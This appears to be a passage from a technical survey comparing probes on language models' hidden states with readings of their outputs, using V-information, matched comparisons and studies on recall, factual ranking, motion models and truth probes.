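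When the software samples answers, a single answer gives very little information about the logits. In the example with two logits, the model would answer "one" with probability 0.12 if the label is 0 and 0.27 if it is 1, so a single answer has 0.03 bits of mutual information with the label. A few hundred samples for the same prompt would identify the label almost with certainty, because the frequency of "one" would be close to either 0.12 or 0.27.

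When a model writes a long text, it computes new hidden states for every token, and its written reasoning can produce an answer that no practical probe could have found in the hidden state at the end of the prompt. A comparison between hidden states and such a text should therefore include the hidden states computed while the model was writing.

### Conditional V-information

A hidden state can do worse than the output and still contain information the output lacks. Hewitt and colleagues describe the same problem for parts of speech, using a hypothetical representation that encodes a word's tag only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Most words are not very ambiguous, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on word identity, even though the representation supplies exactly the information that word identity lacks.

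Conditional V-information measures what a representation R adds to a baseline B:

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B,R)

To estimate it, one trains a baseline probe on B, with zeros in place of R, and a joint probe on B and R. The estimate is the baseline probe's log loss minus the joint probe's.

Comparing two separate scores is a different calculation:

I_V(R → Y) − I_V(B → Y) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|R)

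Here the probe on R doesn't take B as input, so any information that only B contains counts against R. The joint probe can ignore B, so its best log loss is no higher than the best log loss of a probe on R alone. Conditional V-information is therefore at least as large as the difference between the scores.

The difference between the V-information in R and in B can be far from the amount R adds to B. Suppose the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits, B and R, and the predictors can multiply their inputs as well as add them. Each bit alone has 0 bits of V-information about the label, so the difference is 0, but R adds a full bit to B. If R were an exact copy of B, the difference would also be 0, but R would add nothing.

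Conditional V-information is never negative if V lets the observer ignore any part of the input while using the rest, because an observer with both B and R can then still use the best predictor from B alone. Linear probes meet this condition because they can set the weights for R to zero. Hewitt and colleagues' counterexample is a neural network with a frozen random first layer, which mixes B and R before any trainable weight can separate them.

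They tested linear probes on ELMo and RoBERTa. The baseline was layer 0, which represents each word without its context. Some of the RoBERTa results appear below in bits, calculated from the log losses they report.

| Label | Layer 4 minus layer 0 | Layer 12 minus layer 0 | Layer 4 given layer 0 | Layer 12 given layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.226 | 0.219 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.841 | 0.722 | 0.873 | 0.784 |
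| Named entity | 0.224 | 0.200 | 0.227 | 0.206 |

For parts of speech, the advantage over layer 0 is 20% smaller at layer 12 than at layer 4 when measured by subtraction, but only 3% smaller when measured by conditioning on layer 0. The later layers therefore lose mainly information that the word itself already provides, and keep nearly all of what the context adds. Conditioning also makes the decline for grammatical relations somewhat smaller, but it hardly changes the pattern for named entities.

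In ELMo, layer 1's lead over layer 2 on parts of speech was 0.04 bits when measured by subtraction, but 0.02 bits when conditioned on layer 0. This drop supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that part of the lead comes from words being easier to identify in layer 1.

The estimates are inexact, so differences of about a hundredth of a bit are too small to interpret. For sentiment at RoBERTa's layer 4, for example, subtraction gives 0.098 bits and the conditional estimate is 0.090 bits, even though the true conditional value can't be smaller than the true difference.

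### The matched comparison

A test for hidden knowledge uses the model's output as the baseline. Ghorbani (2026), in *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate*, does this for models that generate human movement by removing noise in steps. At each step, the model computes an estimate of the finished movement from its activations and the noisy input, and this estimate serves as the baseline. Ghorbani's rule, which applies equally to language models, is that knowledge should be called hidden only if a reading of the internal state outperforms an equally flexible reading of the output, or adds information to it.

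A matched comparison uses the same labels, predictive family, training data and loss for the hidden state and the model's output. If the state scores higher, it provides usable information about the labels beyond that in the output, because the conditional V-information is at least as large as the difference between the scores. The state can also provide such information when it scores no higher than the output.

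Comparing a hidden state fairly with the model's output takes some care because the two differ in size. A linear probe has thousands of weights for a hidden state and two parameters for a logit difference, so the hidden state is at a disadvantage when there are few labels. Ghorbani shows this with a label for how well balanced the moving body is. A formula applied to the model's own estimate of the movement explained about 78% of the label's variance with either 25 or 200 training prompts. A probe on the activations explained 62% with 25 prompts and 86% with 200, so it did worse than the formula with less data and better with more. A probe trained on the model's estimate did better than the activation probe with both 25 and 200 prompts.

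The joint probe has even more inputs and may score lower than the output alone only because it is harder to train. Ghorbani therefore lets the procedure use the output alone if that gives a lower validation error.

A result of zero is informative only if the procedure could have detected a signal. To check this, Ghorbani took the part of the label that the probe on the output failed to predict, mixed it with noise and added it to the activations along a random direction. The weakest of these signals, which should have raised the explained share of variance by half a percentage point, raised it by 1.3 points. The real activations raised it by 0.0 points. They also added nothing for flight, but did add something for how fast a jumping body falls.

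For numerical labels like these, Ghorbani derives a formula that turns explained variance into bits:

I_V(state → Y | output) = ½ log₂ [(1 − R² from output) / (1 − R² from both)]

Raising R² from 0.80 to 0.90 adds 0.5 bits, whereas raising it from 0.10 to 0.20 adds only 0.085. The predictor here also fits the width of its bell curve, so the result doesn't depend on the unit of measurement, unlike the earlier result for linear regression with a fixed width.

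### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter gets these results for a balanced true/false label on held-out statements, using linear probes.

| Reading | Saving (bits) |
|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 0.35 |
| Recalibrated output | 0.55 |
| Hidden state | 0.70 |
| Hidden state and output together | 0.72 |

The usual comparison would give a gap of 0.70 − 0.35 = 0.35 bits. Recalibrating the output reduces the gap by 0.20 bits, to 0.15. The conditional V-information of the hidden state, given the output, is 0.72 − 0.55 = 0.17 bits. Given the hidden state, the output adds only 0.02 bits.

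The experimenter can estimate the sampling error of each of these differences by subtracting one loss from the other for each statement. If the results have a standard deviation of 1 bit across 600 statements, the standard error is 0.04 bits. Relative to that error, the 0.17-bit difference is well above zero, but the 0.02-bit difference is not.

The meaning of the 0.17 bits depends on the layer and on how much of the output the experimenter read. If the hidden state is the rescaled final one and the experimenter read only the logits for "true" and "false", the algebra above shows that the best linear probe on all the logits would match the best one on the hidden state. The output therefore also contained the extra information, in the logits of other tokens. If the hidden state comes from a middle layer, the experimenter has to train a probe on all the logits to test whether the output contains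 the extra information. If that probe also saves only 0.55 bits, linear probes can extract information from the middle layer that they can't extract from the full output.

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be uninformative. If the logit difference ranks true statements above false ones but the cut-off is in the wrong place, recalibration fixes the answers. If the logit difference ranks statements no better than chance but a probe on the hidden state succeeds, the output layer is using the wrong direction in the hidden state, and moving the cut-off won't help. If the probe also fails, the hidden state contains nothing that a linear probe can recover.

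A hidden state can improve predictions without adding information about the fact itself. Suppose an output is right 70% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.7, so recalibration can't improve it. Half of the statements are about rivers, where it is right 90% of the time, and half are about cities, where it is right 50% of the time. The output alone saves 0.119 bits on average. A nonlinear probe that also gets the topic from the hidden state can use the output's verdicts on rivers and ignore those on cities, which saves 0.266 bits on average. The hidden state therefore adds 0.147 bits by supplying only the topic.

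Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use the term "grouping loss" for the loss from treating such cases alike. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in language models, including when the groups come from the models' top-layer embeddings. An experimenter can test for this effect by adding the topic to the baseline. If the hidden state then adds nothing, its earlier gain came from the topic.

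### Answers of several tokens

Many answers are longer than one token, so they have no single logit to recalibrate. The model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. Suppose one candidate is a single token with a probability of 0.40, and another has three tokens with probabilities of 0.40, 0.95 and 0.95. The candidates tie if only their first tokens are compared. The whole-answer probability favours the short candidate (0.40 against 0.36), but the average per token (the geometric mean) favours the long one (0.71 against 0.40). An experimenter who chooses among these scores after seeing the results can make the output look better or worse, so it is safer to give the output probe all three as inputs.

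The hidden state at the end of the prompt determines only the logits for the first token of the answer, and later logits can reveal more. Nazir and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities. For Llama 2 Chat, it recovered 24% of the prompts exactly when given the probabilities for the first generated token, and 41% when given those for 16 tokens. If the output probe uses the logits at every token of the answer, the state probe also needs the hidden states at those positions for the comparison to be matched.

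Villuri and colleagues avoid the problem by showing the model a candidate answer and asking whether it is correct. This also prevents a probe from using clues in the answer's wording or length. When the models wrote their own conclusions, those clues predicted correctness about as well as hidden states did. But recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one, so the result may not carry over to open questions. Even when asked a yes-or-no question, a model that can reply freely may use neither word, as their largest model did in 113 of 1,200 replies. Choosing whichever of the two answer tokens had the higher logit avoided this.

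### What the probes can miss

Two equally flexible probes may both be too weak. Ghorbani re-examined a claim that a video model's compressed input contains no sign of whether a filmed event is physically possible. The claim rested on linear probes that performed at chance on that input. Ghorbani's linear probes also did little better than chance, picking the possible video from a matched pair 50% to 55% of the time. When Ghorbani instead gave the probes the absolute size of the change from frame to frame in each part of the picture, accuracy rose to 78%. The compressed input did contain the information, but in a form that linear probes could not use. The same could happen with a language model's logits, so if a probe fails on the output, researchers should try simple nonlinear functions of the logits before concluding that the output lacks the information.

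An ideal observer of the hidden state would predict at least as well as an ideal observer of the logits, because the model computes the logits from that state. Trained probes can also reverse this order. At an early checkpoint, Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe on 25 candidate logits had a much lower log loss on the model's errors than the probe on the final hidden state. The probes had only 20 training examples per class and had to generalize to a new prompt template, which was evidently harder for the probe with more inputs.

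A finding that the hidden state adds nothing is also provisional, because a stronger probe might extract more from it. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule this out.

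## Measured gaps between hidden states and outputs

Most reports of a gap between a model's hidden states and its output come from experiments that train a probe on the hidden states but train nothing on the output. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) found one of the widest such gaps on a task that needs no knowledge of the world. Each prompt assigns a word to KEY1, such as "apple", later assigns another word to KEY2, such as "banana", and ends with a request for the value of KEY1. Filler text separates these three parts and repeats "banana" 12 times.

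### A value that the model fails to repeat

With 256 tokens of filler in each gap, Qwen2.5-3B answered 20% of 800 prompts correctly. Of its errors, 64% were words from a list of about 50 candidates, and the rest weren't on the list.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the answer position, using half of the prompts, and tested them on the other half. When the model had given a wrong candidate, the probe on the final layer recovered the correct word 74% of the time, compared with 2% for a random guess among 50 words. A probe on a middle layer recovered it only 8% of the time.

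The table also includes a second task, in which one key takes three values in turn and the correct answer is the first. In the first accuracy column, the model's answer is its highest-scoring candidate, even if a token outside the candidate set scored higher. The two columns in bits come from a formula explained below.

| Task | Filler tokens per gap | Model's accuracy, all prompts | Bound on used information (bits) | Probe's accuracy, wrong-candidate errors | Same formula for the probe (bits) |
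|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 25.5% | 0.64 | 73.9% | 3.35 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 0 | 39.0% | 1.25 |
| One key, three values | 256 | 7.4% | 0.06 | 35.4% | 1.08 |
| One key, three values | 512 | 0.0% | 0 | 12.4% | 0.18 |

The 2% baseline is lenient. A two-key prompt assigns only two words, so a guesser who could see which two would be right half the time. The probe beats that guesser with 256 tokens of filler but not with 512. On the second task the guesser would be right a third of the time, and the probe's best score is 35%. (A score below this stricter baseline doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe must also work out which words the prompt contains.)

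The comparison was unequal because the probe learned from 400 labelled prompts, while the researchers read the output without any training. The probe also used the final layer, where a linear probe on all the logits should do about as well, except for anything that depends on the hidden state's length before rescaling. The logits may therefore still contain the correct word, and the 74% shows only that the highest logit often belongs to a different one.

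When Karim and colleagues restated the correct assignment every 128 tokens, accuracy with 1,024 tokens of filler rose from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model can do the task when the evidence is close by. They also copied activations from prompts with harmless filler into prompts where the model had failed. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the output of one late attention layer restored 18% of the correct word's lost lead over its competitor, while copying the output of the last feed-forward layer increased the loss by 20%. They conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer. However, copying the output of the last feed-forward layer in a Llama model helped slightly, which doesn't fit that conclusion.

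### From an error rate to bits

Karim and colleagues describe the gap with two mutual informations. Let Y be the correct word, R the hidden state and A the candidate with the highest logit. The available information is I(R;Y) and the used information is I(A;Y). The routing efficiency, I(A;Y)/I(R;Y), lies between 0 and 1 by the data-processing inequality.

Used information has a lower bound that depends only on the error rate ε and the number of candidates M, provided that all candidates are equally likely to be correct:

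I(A;Y) ≥ log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

This is a form of Fano's inequality. Before seeing the model's answer, an observer needs log₂ M bits to identify the correct word. Afterwards, the observer needs at most h(ε) bits to learn whether the answer is right. In the fraction ε of cases where it is wrong, the observer needs at most log₂(M − 1) more bits to identify the correct word. For 50 candidates and an error rate of 74.5%, the bound is 5.64 − 0.82 − 4.18 = 0.64 bits.

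A high error rate does not imply little used information, although Karim and colleagues interpret the bound that way. A model that always answers with the word after the correct one on a fixed list is wrong every time, but its answer identifies the correct word, so the used information is the full 5.64 bits. Proving a gap requires an upper limit on how much information the output contains, and Fano's inequality gives only a lower limit.

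Putting the probe's 74% accuracy into the same formula gives 3.35 bits. Karim and colleagues call this figure a proxy because they measured the accuracy only on errors. The correct words are equally common across all prompts by design, but not necessarily among the errors. If every error had "apple" as its correct answer, a probe that always predicted "apple" would score 100% and the formula would give 5.64 bits, although the probe had extracted nothing. Subtracting 0.64 from 3.35 would also mix two sets of prompts, since 0.64 describes all prompts and 3.35 describes only the errors.

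Available information has the usual weakness of Shannon mutual information in probing. By the injectivity theorem, it should be the full 5.64 bits at every distance, even in an untrained model. Karim and colleagues prove that information shrinks geometrically when it must pass through a long chain of lossy steps. But attention lets the last position read directly from the position where the prompt assigns the word, so a transformer need not lose information this way. The probe's fall from 74% to 39% measures a loss of linearly extractable information.

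### What reaches the logits

Ravulapalli and Chadha used a similar task for their matched test on Pythia-1.4B, described earlier. Each prompt paired six names with six tasks drawn from a set of 25, followed by distracting text and a question about one name's task. On 193 test prompts that the fully trained model got wrong, the probe on the 25 candidate logits had a log loss 0.01 bits lower than the probe on the final hidden state. The 95% interval ran from 0.26 bits in favour of the logits to 0.23 bits in favour of the hidden state. These figures assume the paper gives its losses in nats, as is usual. Across all 250 test prompts, the hidden-state probe's loss was 0.14 bits lower, with an interval that also included zero.

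The test was unlikely to detect a moderate difference. On the errors, the hidden-state probe was right 14% of the time and the logit probe 18%. Picking one of the six tasks in the prompt at random would give 17%. Neither probe had learned much that carried over to the new prompt wording.

Other probes in the same study did far better. In a second implementation, a probe on one layer, chosen using separate data, recovered the correct task on 95% of the prompts that the final model failed. Nobody compared that layer with all the logits under matched conditions. The best layer's lead over the final layer also grew during training, to 32 percentage points, so much of what a linear probe can extract from earlier layers is harder to extract from the final layer.

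Ravulapalli and Chadha also measured the probability the model gave the correct task, using 400 prompts at each stage of training. At step 1,000, early in training, the model made 330 errors, and a probe was right on 75 of them. In 11 of those 75 cases, the model gave the correct task a probability of at least one sixth. By the end of training, the model made 272 errors, a probe was right on 225 of them, and the correct task had a probability of at least one sixth in 78 of those 225. More of the remaining errors were therefore near misses. In the other 147 cases, the correct task had a probability below one sixth, but the pattern of logits could still identify it, as the example with two logits showed.

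The layers that the probes read can influence the model's answer. In the final model, adding a vector that pointed from the model's answer towards the probe's answer corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random vector of the same length corrected 21. A vector towards the true answer corrected 241. At step 8,000, the vector towards the true answer already corrected 239 of 298 errors, but the vector towards the probe's answer corrected only 56. Adding a vector could therefore correct most errors well before the probe was much use for choosing the vector's direction.

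Ravulapalli and Chadha also had six models follow the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model predicted the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the values present would. The probe did not beat the logits in any of the six models.

Most of these comparisons concern the answer the model was asked to give, but Fedzechkina and colleagues studied facts that the question didn't ask for. They showed three vision-language models computer-generated scenes of simple objects and asked for a one-word answer to whether a particular object was present. They then used linear probes to predict other facts about the scene from the hidden states or from the logits for that word. The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The last row is an average error, so lower is better.

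| What the probe predicts | Baseline | 2 logits | 30–40 logits | 500–600 logits | Best hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the object in question | 12% | 14% | 84% | 85% | 85% |
| Its size | 50% | 56% | 73% | 87% | 89% |
| Its position on a 3 × 3 grid | 11% | 11% | 18% | 35% | 37% |
| Number of other objects (average error) | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 0.84 | 0.60 |

The logits for "yes" and "no" contain almost none of this information, but a few hundred logits contain nearly as much as the best hidden layer, except about the number of other objects. The question often names the colour, as in "Is there a blue sphere?", which makes the colour result less impressive. The researchers therefore separated attributes that the question mentioned from those it didn't, and could still predict the unmentioned ones from the logits well above chance. The questions never give the object's position,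 so it must come from the image. With the nine positions weighted equally, Fano's inequality gives at least 0.33 bits of information about position for the hidden layer, 0.29 for 500–600 logits and 0.03 for 30–40.

Both sets of probes were linear and used the same images and labels, so the comparison is close to matched. It slightly favours the hidden states, because the researchers could choose the best layer for those but used only the final layer's logits. They also simulated a commercial service that reveals only the 20 highest logits for each reply. Colour accuracy then fell to 48% at best, so a user of such a service gets much less information about colour than the full output contains.

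### A motion model whose output can be measured

To measure what a language model's output contains, an experimenter has to choose how to read the logits, and a poor choice makes the hidden states look more informative by comparison. The movement models that Ghorbani studied avoid much of this difficulty because they output an estimate of the whole movement at each denoising step. Simple formulas give the body's balance, or the rate at which it falls, directly from the estimated joint positions. The same formulas label the finished movement, so the labels don't depend on annotators' judgment.

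With movement models, researchers can also check whether a signal in the activations shows up in the estimate a few steps later, which a single next-token prediction does not allow.

Ghorbani tested the 50-step and 1,000-step versions of a model called MDM, as well as MotionDiffuse, which has a different design. Each generated 3,000 movements from 250 written descriptions, and nearly as many from a second set of descriptions with more jumps. The table shows the share of variance (R²) in the finished movement's label that each reading explained after a fifth of the steps. For the tuned probes, Ghorbani used separate descriptions to choose among linear and neural-network probes, in the same way for each input.

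| Label and model | Formula on the estimate | Linear probe on a layer | Tuned probe on the estimate | Tuned probe on the layer | Tuned probe on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, MDM (50 steps) | 0.784 | 0.850 | 0.889 | 0.863 | 0.889 |
| Balance, MotionDiffuse | 0.124 | 0.620 | 0.823 | 0.700 | 0.823 |
| Fall rate, MDM (50 steps) | 0.152 | 0.374 | 0.351 | 0.427 | 0.428 |
| Fall rate, MDM (1,000 steps) | 0.161 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 0.309 | 0.363 |
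| Fall rate, MotionDiffuse | 0.289 | 0.326 | 0.365 | 0.326 | 0.390 |

The first two columns of results show the usual comparison, between a trained probe on the layer and a fixed reading of the estimate. For balance in MotionDiffuse, this comparison makes the layer seem to be ahead by 0.50. With equally flexible probes, the estimate is ahead by 0.12, and adding the layer to it gains nothing. On MDM, the estimate has a small lead, but only when its probe also gets the physical quantities that Ghorbani calculated from the estimate. Without them, the two roughly tie.

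The fall rate of jumps is the exception. In the 50-step version of MDM, the layer raises R² from 0.351 to 0.428, which is 0.09 bits by the formula for conditional V-information given earlier. The gain is 0.08 bits in the 1,000-step version and 0.03 in MotionDiffuse, where it disappeared in one of two repetitions. Even here, the usual comparison gives a difference in R² nearly three times as large as the layer's actual contribution in the 50-step version. That contribution shrinks to 0.043 after two fifths of the steps and to less than 0.02 after three fifths, because the estimate itself has become a better predictor of the fall rate.

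The result depends on the predictive family. When Ghorbani allowed only linear probes, the layers did improve predictions of balance and flight, raising R² by up to 0.02 on MDM and by 0.05 to 0.07 on MotionDiffuse. An experimenter who never tried a nonlinear probe on the output would have reported hidden knowledge in both.

This shows that a difference of 0.50 in R² can come entirely from how the experimenter reads the output. It doesn't predict the size of the gap in a language model, whose logits describe the next token rather than a complete answer.

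### Ranking the answers to factual questions

The best-known evidence for hidden knowledge in language models comes from Gekhman and colleagues, who asked roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone is married to, who makes a product, which label a musician records for and who wrote a book. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one from the dataset if it was missing. Another language model judged which answers were correct. They then paired correct answers with incorrect answers to the same question. The measure K is the fraction of these pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score.

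They computed K for one internal score and three output scores. The internal score came from a linear probe on the hidden state after the model had read the question and a candidate answer. The output scores were the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether the answer was correct. K was higher for the probe than for the best output score on all four kinds of question in all three models, which were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and a 7B Mistral model. The relative gap averaged 40% across the three models, with averages of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

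The best output score was always the probability of "True". Models can therefore recognize some correct answers that they fail to produce when asked an open question. Llama's gap is small mainly because of this score, as its other two output scores were much worse than the probe.

Both sides of the comparison use the same questions and candidate answers, but only the probe learned from the roughly 2,000 training questions. Recalibrating an output score wouldn't close the gap, because shifting or rescaling a score doesn't change how it ranks the answers. A probe trained on the output might close it, since it could combine the three scores or use other logits. By the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every possible score based on its output probabilities. That includes scores from a trained probe, but the experiment tried only three fixed formulas.

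A percentage gap in K is also hard to interpret, because random scoring already gives a K of 0.5. Suppose K rises from 0.60 to 0.84, a relative gap of 40%. If we use each set of scores to predict which answer in a pair is correct, with equal confidence in every pair, the information gained rises about 13-fold, from 0.03 bits per pair to 0.37.

K measures only how answers are ranked, so it doesn't reflect how confident a probe is, as an example from the paper shows. The question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. Gemma's probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above the four wrong ones, so K was 1. Yet it gave "Volvo" only an 8% probability of being correct. Its average log loss over the six answers was 0.82 bits, hardly better than the 0.92 bits from giving each answer a probability of one third. The "True" score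 had a K of 0.625 and a log loss of 1.71 bits, because it gave the wrong answer "BMW Group" a probability of about 98%. Recalibration could remove much of that loss, so the raw difference between the two losses would overstate the probe's advantage.

K has the advantage of comparing answers only within a question, so a probe can't score well just by recognising easy questions. A matched comparison in bits could keep this advantage by having each probe pick the correct answer from a pair, with the order chosen at random so that guessing gives a loss of exactly 1 bit. One probe would get the hidden states for the two answers, a second would get the logits from the same positions, and a third would get both. All three would train on the same 2,000 questions. If the second probe did as well as the first, the original gap would mostly reflect training. If the third beat the second, the difference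 would be the usable information that the hidden states add to the logits, in bits per pair.

The study's most surprising result is that in 9% of the questions, none of the model's 1,000 samples was correct, but when the correct answer was added to them, the probe ranked it above every wrong one. It seems unlikely that the probe was relying on how probable each answer was. The correct answers in its training data were the model's top answers, so a probe that had learned to favour probable answers would have ranked these never-sampled ones low. The practical gain was modest. Choosing the sample that the probe ranked highest gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 22.3% for the most probable sample and 21.2% for greedy decoding.

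### Reading every layer through the output head

All the probes so far had to be trained on labels. Kim, Lamb and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting LLM Hallucination Through Layer-wise Information Deficiency*, do without labels by passing each layer's hidden state through the model's own output head, much as the logit lens does. They wanted to detect questions that an accompanying passage doesn't answer, since models often invent an answer to these. For layer ℓ they compute

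I(ℓ) = log loss on the question without the passage − log loss on the question with the passage

in bits per token, and add up the results over all layers. They call the sum layer-wise usable information.

The quantity differs from V-information in important ways, despite its name. Each layer has one fixed predictor, so the score can be negative. Adding the scores across layers also counts the same information repeatedly. If the passage saves 0.1 bits per token at each of 32 layers, the sum is 3.2 bits, although the output saves only 0.1. The score also measures how well a passage predicts the wording of a question, which is at best a sign that the passage contains the answer.

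One of the paper's examples uses a story about a fish named Asta. The question "What was the name of the fish?" scores −6.8, and "Were they excited?", which the story doesn't answer, scores −7.7. Adding the instruction "Is this answerable?" to the prompt changes the scores to 0.2 and −0.4. The answerable question scores higher both times, but the instruction raises each score by about 7, while the two questions differ by less than 1. A threshold that separates the questions with one prompt would therefore fail with the other. Kim and colleagues see the effect of the instruction as a strength, because they also want to measure how clear a prompt is. They tested Llama 3 and Phi-3 models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and report that the sum detects unanswerable questions better than the final layer alone.

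Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) use the measure to score sampled answers in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. For each answer, they compute how much the question reduces the log loss on that answer at each layer, sum the reductions across layers, and rescale the totals across the answers sampled for that question. The final score averages this value with the answer's frequency among the samples.

They use the score in conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of answers instead of one. The method sets a threshold using a few hundred or thousand questions with known answers, then keeps every sampled answer that scores above it. If new questions come from the same distribution, the set contains a correct answer at least as often as the user requires, say 90% of the time. No threshold can achieve that rate if too many questions have no correct answer among the samples. The guarantee holds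 for any score, but a better score gives smaller sets.

Wang and colleagues tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. They report that the new score balances errors and set size better than scores based on the output, most clearly when the threshold came from one academic subject and the test questions from another, a case where the guarantee no longer applies. The comparison uses the same sampled answers and procedure for every score, but half of the new score is answer frequency, which is itself a property of the output. Isolating the hidden layers' contribution requires a baseline that combines answer frequency with the same calculation for the final layer only.

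The score can also be higher for a wrong answer than for the correct one. For the Volvo question, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.012. Suppose each is a single token with a probability of 0.0001 when the model doesn't see the question. At the final layer, seeing the question then saves 12.9 bits on the wrong answer and 6.9 on the correct one. Earlier layers could reverse that order, but the definition doesn't require them to, because it doesn't take into account which answer is correct.

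The table summarises the designs and the main result of each study.

| Study | Models and task | Hidden-state side | Output side | Main result | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, repeating a word from the prompt | Linear probe, final layer | Highest-scoring candidate | Probe right on 74% of wrong-candidate errors | No, only the probe was trained |
| Ravulapalli and Chadha | Pythia-1.4B, recalling a pairing from the prompt | Linear probe, final state | Linear probe, 25 logits | Logits ahead by 0.01 bits on errors, interval includes zero | Yes, but both probes were weak |
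| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Three vision-language models, facts not asked for | Linear probe, best layer | Linear probe, 2 to about 600 logits | A few hundred logits nearly equal the best layer on most facts | Nearly, measured mostly in accuracy |
| Ghorbani | Three motion models, physics of the finished movement | Tuned probe, one layer | Tuned probe, model's estimate | Layer adds nothing for balance, up to 0.09 bits for fall rate | Yes |
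| Gekhman and colleagues | Three language models, factual questions | Linear probe, best layer | Three fixed scores | Average relative gap of 40% in ranking | No, only the probe was trained |
| Kim and colleagues | Llama 3 and Phi-3, unanswerable questions | Output head on all layers | Final layer and other uncertainty scores | Sum over layers reported as the better detector | Partly, no training on either side |
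| Wang and colleagues | Five language models, sets of answers | Output head on all layers, plus answer frequency | Frequency and entropy scores | Better balance of errors and set size reported | Partly, same answers and procedure |

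## Whether usable information amounts to knowledge

Suppose a matched comparison shows that a linear probe extracts 0.17 bits more about the truth of statements from the hidden states and full output together than from the full output alone. Whether the model knows something it doesn't say then depends on what knowledge requires beyond usable information. Baker and colleagues distinguish four properties of an internal state. The state can carry information about something, which only means that the two are statistically dependent. The information can be useful for the system's goals. It can be in a format that later stages could process. The system can also actually use the information, so that the state affects what happens downstream.

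Mutual information measures whether a state carries information, and V-information measures whether that information is in a format that a given family of predictors can use. Neither depends on goals, so a probe for whether a statement has an odd number of letters is scored in the same way as a probe for truth. Neither measures whether the model itself uses the information. For instance, researchers trained an attention head to extract syntax from BERT, but it had no close counterpart among BERT's own heads.

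Information can also be present but misused. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses, whose visual system preserves an object's location but who reaches to one side of it. When a model answers wrongly but a probe succeeds, the model may similarly be misusing the information, or the probe may have found something that doesn't affect the answer.

### Labels that come from the experimenter

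A truth probe learns from labels that the experimenter supplies. If it scores well, the hidden states contain a pattern that matches those labels, but this doesn't show that the model takes the statements labelled "true" to be true. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the dataset leaves the V-information for logistic probes unchanged, because reversing the signs of the weights w and bias b gives the same losses on the swapped labels.

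The pattern may also represent another property that mostly coincides with truth. Suppose the hidden states perfectly encode what most people believe and contain nothing else about truth. If most people are right about 90% of the true statements and 90% of the false ones, the best truth probe saves 0.531 bits, the same as the probe in the invented case. The experimenter could detect this by relabelling the same statements by popular belief, since a probe for those labels would save the full bit. Conditional V-information would also reveal it, because the hidden states add nothing about truth once the predictor is given what most people believe.

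Both checks need statements on which truth and popular belief differ, and the usual datasets contain few. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that experimenters need settled, unambiguous claims to train and test a truth probe. The true claims in such a set are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners.

Outdated science can help separate usable information from knowledge. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) collected false statements that people of an earlier era would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled a truth probe's scores so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and ordinary true ones averaged 1. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned to play historical figures, the old errors averaged 0.43,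 compared with 0.86 for statements that were true then and now. Fine-tuning had raised the old errors' score by only 0.05, so they apparently averaged nearly 0.4 beforehand. This may be because the probe partly tracks what people have believed or written, although the topics and wording may also have contributed. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is.

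Scoring a probe against the truth also hides false beliefs. Suppose a model consistently treats "Sydney is the capital of Australia" as true, and a probe detects this and gives "true" a probability of 0.9. Because the experimenter's label is "false", the probe's accurate reading of the model counts as an error, with a pointwise V-information of −2.32 bits for a balanced label. If the model had no information and the probe gave 0.5, the score would be 0, so a firm misconception lowers V-information more than ignorance does.

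### True, false and neither

Two-way probes also have trouble with statements about things the model hasn't learned. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) discusses the statement that the city of Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, but if a model's training text never mentioned Bissau, the label "false" doesn't correspond to anything the model has learned. The probe must still divide its probability between "true" and "false". If it gives each 0.5, the experimenter can't tell whether the model lacks the information or the probe failed to find it.

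One study tested probes on 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Some statements contained invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", so no model could have learned whether they were true. Probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified these as true or false, even though an added procedure allowed them to abstain. Probes trained on true statements, false statements and statements with invented names did much better.

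The comparison favours the three-way probes, because only they saw invented names during training. They may have learned to recognise strange names rather than gaps in the model's knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say these artificial statements need further validation.

They also found that the direction separating true statements from all others was not the opposite of the direction separating false ones. The two directions would be exact opposites if the "neither" statements lay on a straight line between the true and the false ones, so the result suggests that "neither" is more than a midpoint. It is weaker evidence that models encode truth and falsehood separately, because the directions that pick out any two of three classes are 120 degrees apart whenever the class averages form an equilateral triangle.

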